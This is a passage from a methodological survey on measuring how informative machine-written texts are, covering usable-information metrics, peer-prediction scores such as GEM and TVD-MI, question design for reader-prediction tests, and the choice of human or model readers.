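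Their definition begins with a set V of forecasting methods that the reader is capable of. H_V(Y) is the lowest average log penalty that any method in V achieves without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any achieves with it. The usable information is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V, decoding the message can raise the usable information from almost nothing to a large amount. Xu, Zhao and colleagues call this a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says it isn't one, because the processing creates no new information. They differ only in wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and usable information doesn't have to obey it.

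To see the effect on a briefing, suppose each town publishes only the length of pipe still to lay and the length its crew lays each week. Dividing the first by the second shows whether the work should finish on time. As before, that conclusion is right 80% of the time. The table shows how many bits of information three versions of the briefing give an ideal reader and a reader who can't do the division.

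| Version of the briefing | Ideal reader | Reader who can't do the division |
|---|---|---|
| Figures only | 0.28 | 0 |
| Figures and the correct conclusion | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Conclusion only, with the division wrong one time in ten | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Adding the conclusion tells the ideal reader nothing new, but it supplies all the information the other reader gets. The careless simplification in the last row loses over a third of the information but is still better for a reader who got nothing from the figures, so which of these two versions ranks higher depends on the reader.

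Usable information can't be negative, because its definition requires that readers be free to ignore the text and uses the best method in V both with and without it. A single person or prompted model may not meet these conditions, so the average gain in a reader-prediction test can fall below zero. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, provided that V is not too complex and no forecast probability is too close to zero.

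### Usable information on single questions

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the measure to single items. They train one model, g′, to predict the answer from the text and another, g, to predict it from an empty input. The pointwise usable information, or PVI, is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

This is the log gain of a reader trained for the task. It can be negative on a single item, even though its average over the whole distribution can't.

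One of Ethayarajh and colleagues' datasets labels sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English. The answer key marks both "Wash you!" and "Cynthia chewed." as unacceptable. "Wash you!" has a PVI of −4.6 bits because the trained model gave "acceptable" a high probability, and "Cynthia chewed." has a PVI of −3.5 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring items had wrong labels. Testers can look for errors in their own answer keys by sorting their questions by gain and checking the answers to those at the bottom.

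PVI also depends on the model used to compute it. Values from different models correlated above 0.80 on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar questions. Training two models for every test takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) instead adapts the measure to models that receive a few examples in the prompt.

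*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) applies usable information to rationales, the written reasons that a person or a model gives for an answer. A rationale can reveal the answer just by repeating it, so REV compares each one with an empty rationale that only joins the question and answer into a sentence. For a question about storing food, the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One trained model predicts the answer from this sentence, and another predicts it from the sentence plus the real rationale. The REV score is the log probability that the second model assigns to the answer minus the log probability that the first model assigns to it.

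On a set of common-sense questions, human rationales averaged 0.79. Rationales from a model that had seen the correct answer averaged 0.78, and those from a model that had to find the answer itself averaged 0.58 or less. Crowdworkers who judged 230 of the questions ranked the sources in the same order. Two earlier accuracy-based metrics gave high scores even to empty rationales.

However, REV scores a rationale against the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and LaMDA, an older Google model, 59%, but their rationales had similar average scores of 0.92 and 0.99. Both models usually gave reasons that supported their answers, including the wrong ones. To find out whether a text informs its readers, a tester has to score the readers' predictions against the truth.

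### Using a second text instead of questions

Several metrics avoid the work of writing good questions by measuring how well the text under evaluation predicts another text on the same subject, called the reference. The reference doesn't have to be a model answer. The approach comes from peer prediction, a method of paying people for opinions that nobody can verify, based on how well each person's report predicts a peer's.

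*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends peer prediction to written reviews with a mechanism called GPPM. To score one review of a scientific paper, a language model first rewrites it and a second person's review in a common style, so that shared habits of phrasing count for less. A model then reads the first review and predicts the second. In one version, the score comes from the probabilities the model gives to the second review's tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other, the model splits the second review into statements and judges how strongly the first review supports each one.

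A variant called GSPPM counts only how much a review improves prediction beyond what the paper's abstract alone allows. With both mechanisms, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4 reviews, which scored higher than GPT-3.5 reviews. The gap between human and model-written reviews was larger with GSPPM.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduces GEM, which adds a no-text baseline. After restating both texts, GEM uses a small language model to compute the log probability of the reference, token by token, with the candidate text in the prompt and again without it. It subtracts the second figure from the first and averages the difference over many items. GEM is thus a log gain in which the "answer" is the whole reference text, and the decomposition into information and reader error applies to it too. A variant, GEM-S, includes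 the abstract of the paper being reviewed in both prompts, so that a candidate gets no credit for repeating it.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues compared these scores with an instructor's grades for students' reviews of project proposals. GEM-S had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the grades, versus 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge. They then replaced real reviews of conference papers with fake ones that a model wrote from the abstract alone. GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the GEM-S scores fell by 0.57.

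GEM depends on the references containing some original human content. If every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o might get the highest score.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) replaces token probabilities with a yes-or-no task. Its metric, TVD-MI, pairs a candidate text with a reference on the same source and with a reference on a different source. A language model judges whether the two texts in each pair share a source. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model accepts plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus 1. If the model accepts 90% of the same-source pairs and rejects 80% of the different-source pairs, the score is 0.7. Guessing scores 0 on average.

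This score estimates a measure related to mutual information but based on total variation distance. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, here the probabilities of each pair of texts when they share a source and when they don't. The score runs from 0 to 1 and isn't in bits. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the score is too low on average unless the model judges the pairs as well as possible.

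Robertson and Koyejo preferred total variation because large amounts of mutual information are hard to certify. They prove that without assumptions about how the texts are distributed, the amount a method can certify grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. By their formula, 1,000 pairs can certify at most about 25 bits with 95% confidence, and two long reviews of the same paper may share far more. The same sample can certify a total variation of up to almost 1, the highest possible value. GEM avoids the problem by assuming that a language model's probabilities are accurate, which is a strong assumption.

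The data-processing inequality holds for total variation as well, so writers can't raise the true value by distorting what they know, but they can raise it by adding material that two texts share and no reader needs. If all reviewers of a paper copied out its title and reference number, a model could match their reviews perfectly using no information about the paper's quality. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge this limit and treat the link between their score and quality as something to check in each field.

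### Comparing the metrics under manipulation

In August 2026, a group that included the developers of GEM and GPPM tested these metrics side by side. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, first describe each metric by four design choices:

- the measure of information, which is either mutual information or its total variation relative;
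- the estimation method, which either computes how much likelier the two texts are together than apart, or has a critic tell matched pairs from mismatched ones;
- the unit of text, which may be a token, a statement or the whole text;
- the source of the predictions, which is either a model's token probabilities or its answers to a prompt.

The workable combinations give twelve metrics, nine of them new. The most successful new one splits the reference into statements and uses a model to judge whether the candidate supports each. It then does the same with references from other tasks. The score is the share of statements the candidate supports in its own reference minus the share it supports in the others. A text that supports 60% of the statements in its own reference and 10% of those in the others scores 0.5. Vague remarks that fit any subject add to both shares and cancel out.

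The seven datasets cover peer review (three), summarisation (two) and question answering (two). Xu, Lu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between metric scores and human ratings on four of them. They also ran 37 tests in which they degraded the texts, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing the overall verdict. A metric fails if its average score doesn't drop significantly. In another 30 tests, they manipulated the texts without adding content, by rephrasing them, padding them with filler or making every claim more extreme, and a metric fails if its average score rises significantly.

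| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| New statement-level metric | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Four model judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

A model judge had the highest correlation with human ratings on every dataset, but manipulation inflated the judges' scores in 18 to 26 of the 30 tests. The wording of the task seems to matter more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests when it scored texts directly and none when it supplied the yes-or-no answers for the new metric. All four judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may be harder to fool.

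Passing all 30 manipulation tests is easy, since a metric that gave every text the same score would do it. TVD-MI's record on these tests is partly due to such insensitivity, because it also missed 15 of the 37 degradations. The new metric's record means more, because its scores fell in 34 of the 37 degradation tests. But its scores agree less well with people's judgments. On news summaries, their correlation with human ratings was 0.21, less than half that of the best judge.

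Some of the recorded failures may not be errors. One degradation replaced a text with a new one that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from minimal context, which for medical questions was just the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, scored these replacements 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. Xu, Lu and colleagues count this as rewarding superficial text. But Haiku has medical knowledge, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply, and some of its answers may have been better than the originals.

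GEM's scores rose slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, when a model rephrased and reorganised conference reviews. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that the new order made the reviews easier to match with the reference. If so, the rewriting increased the usable information and might have helped a human reader too.

They also prove that manipulation can raise a text's expected score by at most 2ε if the expected score is always within ε of the true information, for the original texts and for every manipulated version. Under this condition, a manipulated text's expected score is at most its true information plus ε. By the data-processing inequality, manipulation cannot increase the true information, so the manipulated text's expected score is at most the original's true information plus ε, which is at most the original's expected score plus 2ε.

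The assumption is strong because ε has to cover every manipulation a writer might try, including texts unlike any the metric has been checked on. If the error can reach 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound allows a rise of 0.4. A writer trained to raise the score will also tend to find the texts that the metric overrates most. The 30 tests used fixed manipulations, so they don't show how the metrics would perform against such a writer.

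### What bits leave out

Bits measure how much uncertainty a text removes, regardless of how much the answer matters. If the new manhole covers are equally likely to be any of eight colours, a briefing that names the colour conveys 3 bits. Saying whether the tap water is safe to drink conveys at most 1 bit on average, and only 0.29 bits if residents rightly think it 95% likely to be safe. A writer with room for only one of these facts would therefore score about ten times higher, on average, by giving the colour.

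Every decision problem gives rise to its own proper scoring rule, according to *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. If testers know what decision the readers face, as with the stallholder, they can use the rule that fits it. Otherwise, they have to choose important questions or give the important ones more weight.

Metrics that use a reference text have the same difficulty, because the reference determines what counts. When Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues scored reviews of conference papers, several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer on GEM. They then added the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated to both prompts, so that repeating them would not raise the score, and the human reviewers ranked first. They suggest this is probably because models repeat what authors say about their own work, which human reviewers don't do.

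Adding up bits across questions can also count the same information twice. Suppose two of the four stretches of pipe lie north of the river and two lie south. A briefing that reveals the worst stretch scores 2 bits on "Which stretch leaked most?" and 1 more on "Was the worst stretch north or south of the river?", although anyone who knows the first answer knows the second. The total is 3 bits, but the two answers together contain only 2. Testers can correct this by revealing the first answer before the reader forecasts the second, both with and without the briefing.

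## Writing the questions and judging whether they are the right ones

The choice of questions can determine which of two reports scores higher on a reader-prediction test. The tester must choose a source for the questions, draft them, set the answer key, filter out faulty questions and decide how readers will answer. The tester should finish all of this before any model writes the text under test, because question writers who have seen a text tend to ask about what is in it.

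### Sources of questions

| Source | What its questions can reveal | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing question sets and exams | Gaps in what people commonly want to know about a subject | Recent or local matters; models may also have memorised the answers |
| The source document | Facts that the writer left out or garbled | Errors in the source, and claims that the writer added |
| A reference text by a person | Omissions of what that person thought important | Good material that the person left out |
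| The generation itself | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support | Every omission |
| Real users | Needs that no document's author thought of | Facts that users don't know enough to ask about |
| News events that resolve later | Whether the text helps readers judge what is still unknown | Events that newspapers don't report |

In the water main example, suppose the contractor's notes mention a late delivery of pipe but the briefing doesn't. The tester can catch this omission with questions drafted from the notes, but not with questions drafted from the briefing. If the tester asked residents what they wanted to know, many would probably ask when their own water would be off, which may be in neither the minutes nor the notes. But residents who have never heard of the delivery can't ask about it, so the tester also needs questions drafted from the minutes and notes. Residents'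 questions also come without answers, so someone has to find them.

Existing questions take the least work to obtain. Band and colleagues used trivia questions, which came with answers. Exam and textbook questions are closer to what readers need, because a teacher or textbook writer chose them for people learning the subject. For *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* (2025), Lee, Cho and colleagues collected end-of-chapter questions from openly licensed college textbooks in five subjects. But only 23% of the economics questions had a reference answer, so a language model marked answers to the rest from its own understanding of the textbook.

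### Drafting from a document

Many automatic methods choose the answers first and then write questions to fit them. QAEval, the metric in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, picks noun phrases from a human-written reference summary as answers. A model trained on 55,000 human-written questions turns each phrase into a question, such as "Where have several churches been attacked?" for the phrase "Baghdad". Another model tries to answer each question using the summary being scored, or returns nothing if it finds no answer. The score depends on how many of this model's answers match the original phrases.

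The choice of phrases to ask about limits what the test can cover. One of the researchers wrote 801 questions by hand for 20 reference summaries, using three ways of picking phrases, and checked how many of the pieces of content marked by expert annotators the questions covered. Asking only about named people, places and organisations gave about 12 questions per summary and covered 57% of the marked content. Asking about every short noun phrase gave 29 questions per summary and covered 91%, while asking about the longest possible noun phrases gave 17 and covered 77%. Some of the difference reflects the number of questions, but a test that asked only about names would still miss 43% of the marked content.

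Even the best of these methods misses details inside the answer phrase. From a sentence about the arrest of a Turkish novelist, QAEval would generate a question about who was arrested but not about where the novelist came from. Methods that start from short phrases also rarely generate questions about causes, because explaining why something happened often takes a whole clause.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, score a summary without a reference by drafting questions from both the source and the summary. A model uses the source to answer the questions drafted from the summary, and a mismatch suggests that the summary got something wrong. The same model uses only the summary to answer the questions drafted from the source, and a missing answer suggests an omission. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either one is low.

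They compared each half with experts' ratings of news summaries from 16 systems. "Consistency" is how closely the facts in a summary match the article, and "relevance" is how well it sticks to what is important.

| Where the questions come from | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| The source article | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Both, with weights | 0.42 | 0.39 |

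As expected, questions written from the summary are better at catching errors, while questions written from the source are better at catching omissions. Using both kinds together is slightly less accurate on errors but tests for errors and omissions more evenly.

The weights apply only to questions from the source, most of which are about details that no short summary could include. Scialom and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a human-written summary would answer each question, and used that probability as the question's weight. Suppose an article yields three questions with weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and a summary answers only the last two. It would score 2/3 without weights, but scores 0.3/1.2, or 0.25, with them.

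The weights made little difference overall, raising the correlation with relevance from 0.375 to 0.392. But they did separate useful questions from useless ones. The share of important questions that a summary answered correlated with relevance at 0.38, while the share of unimportant questions it answered correlated at −0.06.

These weights reflect what editors at CNN and the Daily Mail put in their summaries. Scialom and colleagues point out that the buyer and seller in a contract may want different information from it, so how good a summary is depends on who reads it. A tester who uses these weights to score a safety report assumes that the report's readers have the same priorities as news editors.

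### Small fixed sets and templates

Other pipelines write a few questions to a fixed plan. The science news metric in *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) uses six questions per scientific paper, which a language model drafts from the abstract. The first two are true-or-false and the next two are multiple-choice, all about stated facts. The last two are multiple-choice and require an inference. Every question includes the option "I do not know the answer."

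One true-or-false statement was that volcanic products midway between basalt and rhyolite were common at Yellowstone in a certain period. The abstract showed that this was false. One generated article discussed both kinds of rock without mentioning that nothing in between had erupted, so its readers had no way to know the statement was false. Few people would notice such an omission by reading the article, but a question written from the source exposes it.

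A second prompt checks the draft questions and replaces any that break the rules. Because people answer the questions before and after reading, each question has to make sense to someone who has never heard of the study. The prompt therefore rejects "Which chemical showed the strongest reported association?" in favor of "Which chemical has the strongest association with oral cavity cancers?" It also rules out questions about methods, monitoring periods and study protocols.

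Under these rules, the preferred wording presents one study's finding as a settled fact, and an article can leave out how the researchers did the study without losing a mark. Soós and colleagues themselves warn that writing for this score could sacrifice "nuance, uncertainty, or scientific caution". A tester could keep the questions self-contained and still cover the evidence, for example by asking whether the link between the chemical and the cancer comes from an experiment or only from observation.

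*Any2Poster* (Vinaykumar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests posters that models make from papers, web pages, slides, videos and other sources. For each source, a language model drafts 20 "verbatim" questions about explicit facts and 20 "interpretive" questions about the main argument and its significance. An appendix, however, gives the number as 10 of each for sources other than research papers. Models that can read images then answer the questions from the poster alone.

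The equal split is arbitrary, but reporting the two groups separately is useful. When the researchers removed the part of their system that recovers the structure of the source, accuracy on verbatim questions fell from 61% to 31%, while accuracy on interpretive questions barely changed, from 84% to 83%. A test with only interpretive questions would have missed the damage. Because the interpretive score held steady even though the poster had lost so many facts, the reader may be inferring those answers from the topic. Scoring the reader without any poster would test this.

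*SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores machine-written surveys of research fields with two sets of questions. The general set has 22 templates that fit any field. Ten are easy and cover definitions, classification and history; eight are medium and cover algorithms, practical guidance and performance; and four are hard and cover future work. The specific set comes from paragraphs in a survey that human experts wrote on the same field.

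Question templates make scores comparable across subjects, but they also reward texts that follow a template. One template question is about whether the survey makes clear predictions for the field. Sun and colleagues observe that machine-written surveys almost always include a section on future directions, while human authors sometimes leave it out to emphasise something else.

The specific questions favour the human survey because every question came from a paragraph that its expert writers chose to include. That survey counts as 10 out of 10, and the best of the four systems scored 3.19. Sun and colleagues plausibly attribute the low scores to shallow detail and weak synthesis, but a second expert survey of the same field would probably lose marks too. Scoring such a survey would show how much of the gap is due to the writer and how much to the source of the questions.

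### Forecasting questions from the news

News reports can supply questions whose answers nobody knew when the text was written. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built an automatic pipeline that turns articles into such questions, and used the questions to train forecasting models. One language model drafted three questions from each of 248,321 articles. Each draft included some background, a closing date, the official source that would settle it and a short answer copied from the article. One of the questions was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

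A second model then checked the drafts, picked the best question from each article and rewrote any wording that gave away the answer.

| After this stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Drafting | 744,963 |
| Removing questions that the article doesn't clearly settle or that aren't about the future | 295,274 |
| Keeping the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Removing questions that contain their own answer | 150,500 |
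| Removing numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Keeping questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Filtering kept only 7% of the draft questions. As a check, another model was given the source article and answered 95% of those correctly. Removing questions with numeric answers cut the set by 59%, so the remaining questions are mostly about names and places. This excludes questions such as how much a project will cost, which matters more to many readers than who will run it.

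The questions for the final test went through stricter checks. Chandak and colleagues started with 1,000 drafts and kept the 85% that a model with web search could answer. They then looked up when each answer first became public, since newspapers sometimes report events late, and dropped questions that had resolved too early. A final review by hand left 302 questions.

Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their study because it was unclear how to grade them. A reader-prediction test could use their questions to grade such forecasts, for example a long report on Ukrainian politics.

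News is a biased sample of what happens. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that newspapers report school closures in one state but rarely report that schools in another stayed open. If a model drafts yes-or-no questions from such reports, too many of the answers will be yes. A company that shuts down also drops out of the news, so no report prompts a question about its revenue the following year, even though that question would have been reasonable to ask beforehand.

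Many such questions are also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One question in a set by Dai and colleagues was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is like this, though they call this judgment subjective. A forecaster who knows where the questions came from can answer yes to the strangest ones.

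The pipeline in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reduces this bias by adding versions of each question that change the place or person, and the answer to many of these should be no. Paleka and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because the altered questions are still oddly specific. A tester could instead start from a list of things that readers regularly need to know, such as whether each of the county's building projects will finish on time, and use the news only to find the answers.

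### Filtering the drafts

| Fault | How to detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | A careful reader with all the source material can't find the answer | "Who first proposed replacing the main?", if no document mentions it |
| Ambiguous | Readers with the same material defend different answers | "When did work start?", if planning began in April and digging in May |
| Duplicate | The answer to one question settles another | "Did the market square leak most?" next to "Which stretch leaked most?" |
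| Answerable without the text | Readers get it right from the wording alone | "Was the old main made of cast iron, chocolate or paper?" |

Ambiguity, the most common reason for rejection in Chandak and colleagues' first filter, can also arise when sources disagree. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports conflicts between news articles from different dates, such as when a later article reports that a candidate has withdrawn from an election. The same question would then have a different answer in the key depending on which article it was drafted from. Adding a date and a named authority to the question fixes many such cases.

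Comparing the wording of questions can miss duplicates, such as the two about the market square, which share few words. A safer test is to give a reader the answer to one question and see whether they can then answer the other.

To find questions whose wording reveals the answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on Dai and colleagues' questions, without any articles. The model had no knowledge of the events, yet it reached up to 80% accuracy on new four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. After the researchers rebuilt the set with a newer question-writing model and better prompts, accuracy was still 55%. The small model must have learned patterns in the question writer's wording, such as true options that sound different from false ones.

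Testers should be careful about removing questions whose answers readers already know. If they remove all of them, only obscure details will remain, and a text will get no credit for explaining the basics to someone who needs them. The no-text baseline already accounts for what a reader knew, so testers only need to remove questions whose wording gives away the answer.

Filters can also make a test easier than it should be. Scialom and colleagues discarded any question that their answering model got wrong when given the original text, and Chandak and colleagues discarded test questions that a model with web search couldn't answer. Both checks remove broken questions, but they also remove sound ones that are too hard for the checking model. A person should review a sample of the rejected questions, especially those that require an inference.

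An even worse mistake would be to drop questions that no reader could answer from any of the model answers. If every model left out the late delivery of pipe, this filter would remove the questions that reveal the omission. Whether a question is answerable should depend only on the source material.

Testers also have to decide what to do when too few questions pass. Sun and colleagues lower their quality threshold in steps from 0.7 to as low as 0.3 until they reach the target number. If they are still short, they relax the checks on the questions themselves, and finally draft from any available passage "with minimal requirements". Subjects with little suitable material can therefore end up with worse questions. Keeping the filter fixed and accepting fewer questions widens the error bars but keeps the questions comparable.

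Filtering made a large difference when Chandak and colleagues trained the same forecasting model on three sets of questions in a controlled comparison. The model got worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, better after training on 30,000 with only the giveaways fixed, and better still after training on 10,000 fully filtered questions. The experiment was about training, but questions too faulty to learn from are unlikely to be good for measuring a text.

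### Answer formats and freezing

A reader who knows nothing gets half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so telling two texts apart takes many questions. Multiple-choice questions are harder to guess but need plausible wrong options. Open questions give readers no list to pick from, but someone has to judge whether a reader's answer means the same as the correct one. Scialom and colleagues point out that a word-overlap measure gives "ACL" a zero when the correct answer is "Association for Computational Linguistics". For questions drawn from the source, they therefore check only whether a summary seems to contain an answer, so a wrong answer can pass.

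Chandak and colleagues used language models to match answers, and two different models agreed on about 97% of them. Their forecasters give one answer and a probability q that it is right. The score is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²,

which is highest when q equals p. The best possible expected score is p², so the forecaster should also name the likeliest answer. Like the log score, this format doesn't need a list of possible answers, but a reader who is torn between two names gets no credit for the second, even if the text did well to narrow the field to those two.

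Readers who give probabilities can express ignorance by spreading them evenly, but readers who have to pick one answer need an "I do not know" option. KnowledgeGain counts this option as wrong but records it separately, so the tester can distinguish a gap in knowledge from a false belief. Under this rule, a reader who doesn't know the answer does better by guessing, since a guess on a true-or-false question earns half a mark on average and "I do not know" earns nothing. Two equally informative texts could then get different scores because one text's readers guessed more often.

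Vinaykumar and colleagues tell their model readers to answer "NA" instead of guessing when a poster lacks the evidence. They also shuffle the options before each round of answers, so that a model that tends to choose the first option gains no advantage.

Finally, the tester freezes the questions, the answer key, the weights and the scoring rule, and records the date. Questions drawn from the generation can't be written in advance, so the tester instead freezes the prompt, the model and the filters that will produce them. If an error in the key turns up later, the tester should correct it for every writer and report the results with and without the correction.

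### How the mix of questions decides the winner

Suppose readers of report A get 90% of factual questions and 40% of causal questions right, while readers of report B get 60% and 70%. Which report scores higher overall depends on how many questions of each type the test contains.

| Mix of questions | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% factual, 20% causal | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 50% factual, 50% causal | 0.65 | 0.65 |
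| 20% factual, 80% causal | 0.50 | 0.68 |

In the first row, A's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Any of these mixes could be right, depending on the reader. A is better for someone checking names and dates, while B is better for an engineer who wants to know why the old pipe failed. But a tester who has a program draft the questions from short noun phrases will probably get a mix close to the first row's without having chosen it.

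SurveyBench has a real example of such a reversal. OpenAI's deep research system had the highest score on five of the seven groups of general questions, including those on history, algorithms and practical guidance. On the specific questions it scored 1.97 out of 10, well behind LLM×MapReduce-V2, which scored 3.19 and wrote by far the longest surveys. The model that answered the questions received only the passages most relevant to each one, so extra length gave a survey more chances to contain a detail without giving the model more to read. A person reading the surveys in full might have preferred the shorter ones.

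The mix of verbatim and interpretive questions also affects how serious a fault appears. In the Any2Poster experiment, losing the source structure would lower the overall score by 24 percentage points if 80% of the questions were verbatim, but by 7 points if 80% were interpretive.

### Choosing questions and weights

The most direct remedy is to find out what readers need. A council could collect the questions that residents send to its help desk, sort them by type and weight each type in the test by its share. Questions drawn from the documents would then cover important facts that residents don't know to ask about, and the tester would disclose the weight given to these questions.

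Another option is to have a model rate the importance of each question. Lee and colleagues tested whether such ratings predict what helps people learn. In their method, QUEST, one language model writes a question for each section of a textbook chapter and another answers it. A simulated student then takes the end-of-chapter exam with access only to these questions and answers.

A question's utility is the average of how much the exam score rises when the student gets only that question and its answer, and how much the score falls when the student gets everything except that pair. If one pair raises the score from 24% to 30% on its own, and removing it from the full set lowers the score from 50% to 48%, its utility is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 percentage points. Including the second quantity gives a question lower utility when other questions already cover the same material.

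A model's rating of a question's relevance to the chapter had a correlation of only 0.10 with the question's utility. An estimate of how much the answer would reduce a model's uncertainty had a correlation of −0.02. Similarity in meaning to an actual exam question had a higher correlation, 0.25. The result for relevance may understate its value, because most questions received high ratings, which left little variation to correlate with utility. The uncertainty estimate used only the first token of each answer, so it is a poor proxy for the information gains in earlier sections.

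Lee and colleagues then trained a question writer on the high-utility questions. The simulated student averaged 55% on the exams after studying its questions, compared with 47% after studying questions from the best prompting method, 44% after studying those from a model trained to imitate exam questions, and 24% with no study. Eight volunteers also made 107 judgments of how useful questions were for solving exam problems. Utility correlated at 0.32 with these judgments, while relevance ratings had almost no correlation with them.

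These were questions to study from, so the results don't carry over directly to questions for testing a report. They do suggest that testers shouldn't rely on a model's opinion of which questions are important. A tester with a real task in mind could borrow the method by giving people the answer to each candidate question and measuring how much better they do the task. Someone still has to choose the task, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a thought-provoking question will appear to have little utility if the exam rewards only memorisation.

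The score is the weighted average of the results for each type of question. The weights don't have to match the number of questions of each type, but a large mismatch makes the score noisy. Suppose a test has 48 factual and 12 causal questions, and the two types have equal weight. Half of report A's score then depends on 12 questions, and the standard error of the total is about 0.07, even if we treat the questions as independent. With 30 questions of each type, it would be about 0.05. The tester should settle the weights before drafting and write enough questions for each heavily weighted type.

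Repeating the comparison with a second and third set of questions shows how much the result depends on who wrote them. The sets should come from different people or models and, if possible, from different material. For example, one could come from the council's minutes, one from residents and one from an engineer who knows the subject. Running the same model with the same prompt three times would mostly produce the same kinds of questions. If A beats B on all three sets, the choice of question writer probably didn't decide the result.

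Testers should also report the weighting at which the ranking changes. For the two reports above, A leads if factual questions carry more than half the weight, and B leads if they carry less. Readers can use that threshold to choose the report that suits their needs, which they can't do if each report has only a single score, such as 0.80 and 0.62.

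## Human, simulated and trained readers

A text's score depends on who reads it as well as on the questions. Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a reader. A model is calibrated for a particular reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated after reading what the model wrote. A briefing that relies on the word "probably" could lead to calibrated forecasts from readers who take it to mean 75% and miscalibrated forecasts from readers who take it to mean 55%.

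Readers' prior knowledge also matters. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compares machine-written summaries of research at three levels of complexity. Readers with the least knowledge of a topic rated their understanding 1.10 higher with the simplest summaries than with the most complex ones. The two most knowledgeable groups rated theirs slightly lower with the simplest summaries, but the difference was not significant. These are self-ratings, not test results, but they suggest that a ranking of writers could change with the audience.

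### People, prompted models and small models

Most tests are meant to measure what people learn, so people are the natural readers, but they are slow and expensive. Language models prompted to read and answer are cheap enough to score thousands of texts, and small models trained to imitate their forecasts are cheaper still. Band and colleagues' training run had 1,500 steps of 512 texts each, or 768,000 readings. At the $0.85 per task they paid crowdworkers, human readings would have cost about $650,000. But the larger model is already a substitute for people, and a small model that imitates it can repeat its mistakes and add new ones.

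Human readers may not represent the intended audience either. *ReLay*, the study of health summaries, started with 128 eligible people without medical training, and its final group was the 50 who completed every stage. All 50 answered a question about risk reduction correctly, and the researchers suspect the group understood health information better than the general public. Even so, its members differed widely in what they knew. About 83% were familiar with depression and 6% with nephritis, a kidney disease.

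A tester who uses a panel of readers should average their scores, not their forecasts. Suppose one reader gives the true answer a probability of 95% and another gives it 35%. Their log scores are −0.07 and −1.51 bits, an average of −0.79. Averaging the forecasts gives 65%, which scores −0.62. Under the log and Brier rules, the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the readers do on average, so using it makes a text that confuses half its readers look better than it is. Reporting the scores of novices and experts separately also shows whether a text helps only one group.

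Personalised texts need a different design, because each reader gets a different text. *ReLay* found that people understood more from summaries tailored to them than from expert-written ones. However, the people who received tailored summaries had first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, so some of the improvement may have come from the conversation. Everyone also read the expert-written summaries first, so practice is another possible explanation.

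### In view or from memory

Readers can answer questions with the text in front of them or from memory. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested both with 4,563 people in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. They had Google's Gemini model simplify 31 short passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and wrote two multiple-choice questions on each passage without seeing the simplified versions. Participants had no educational background in the subject they read about.

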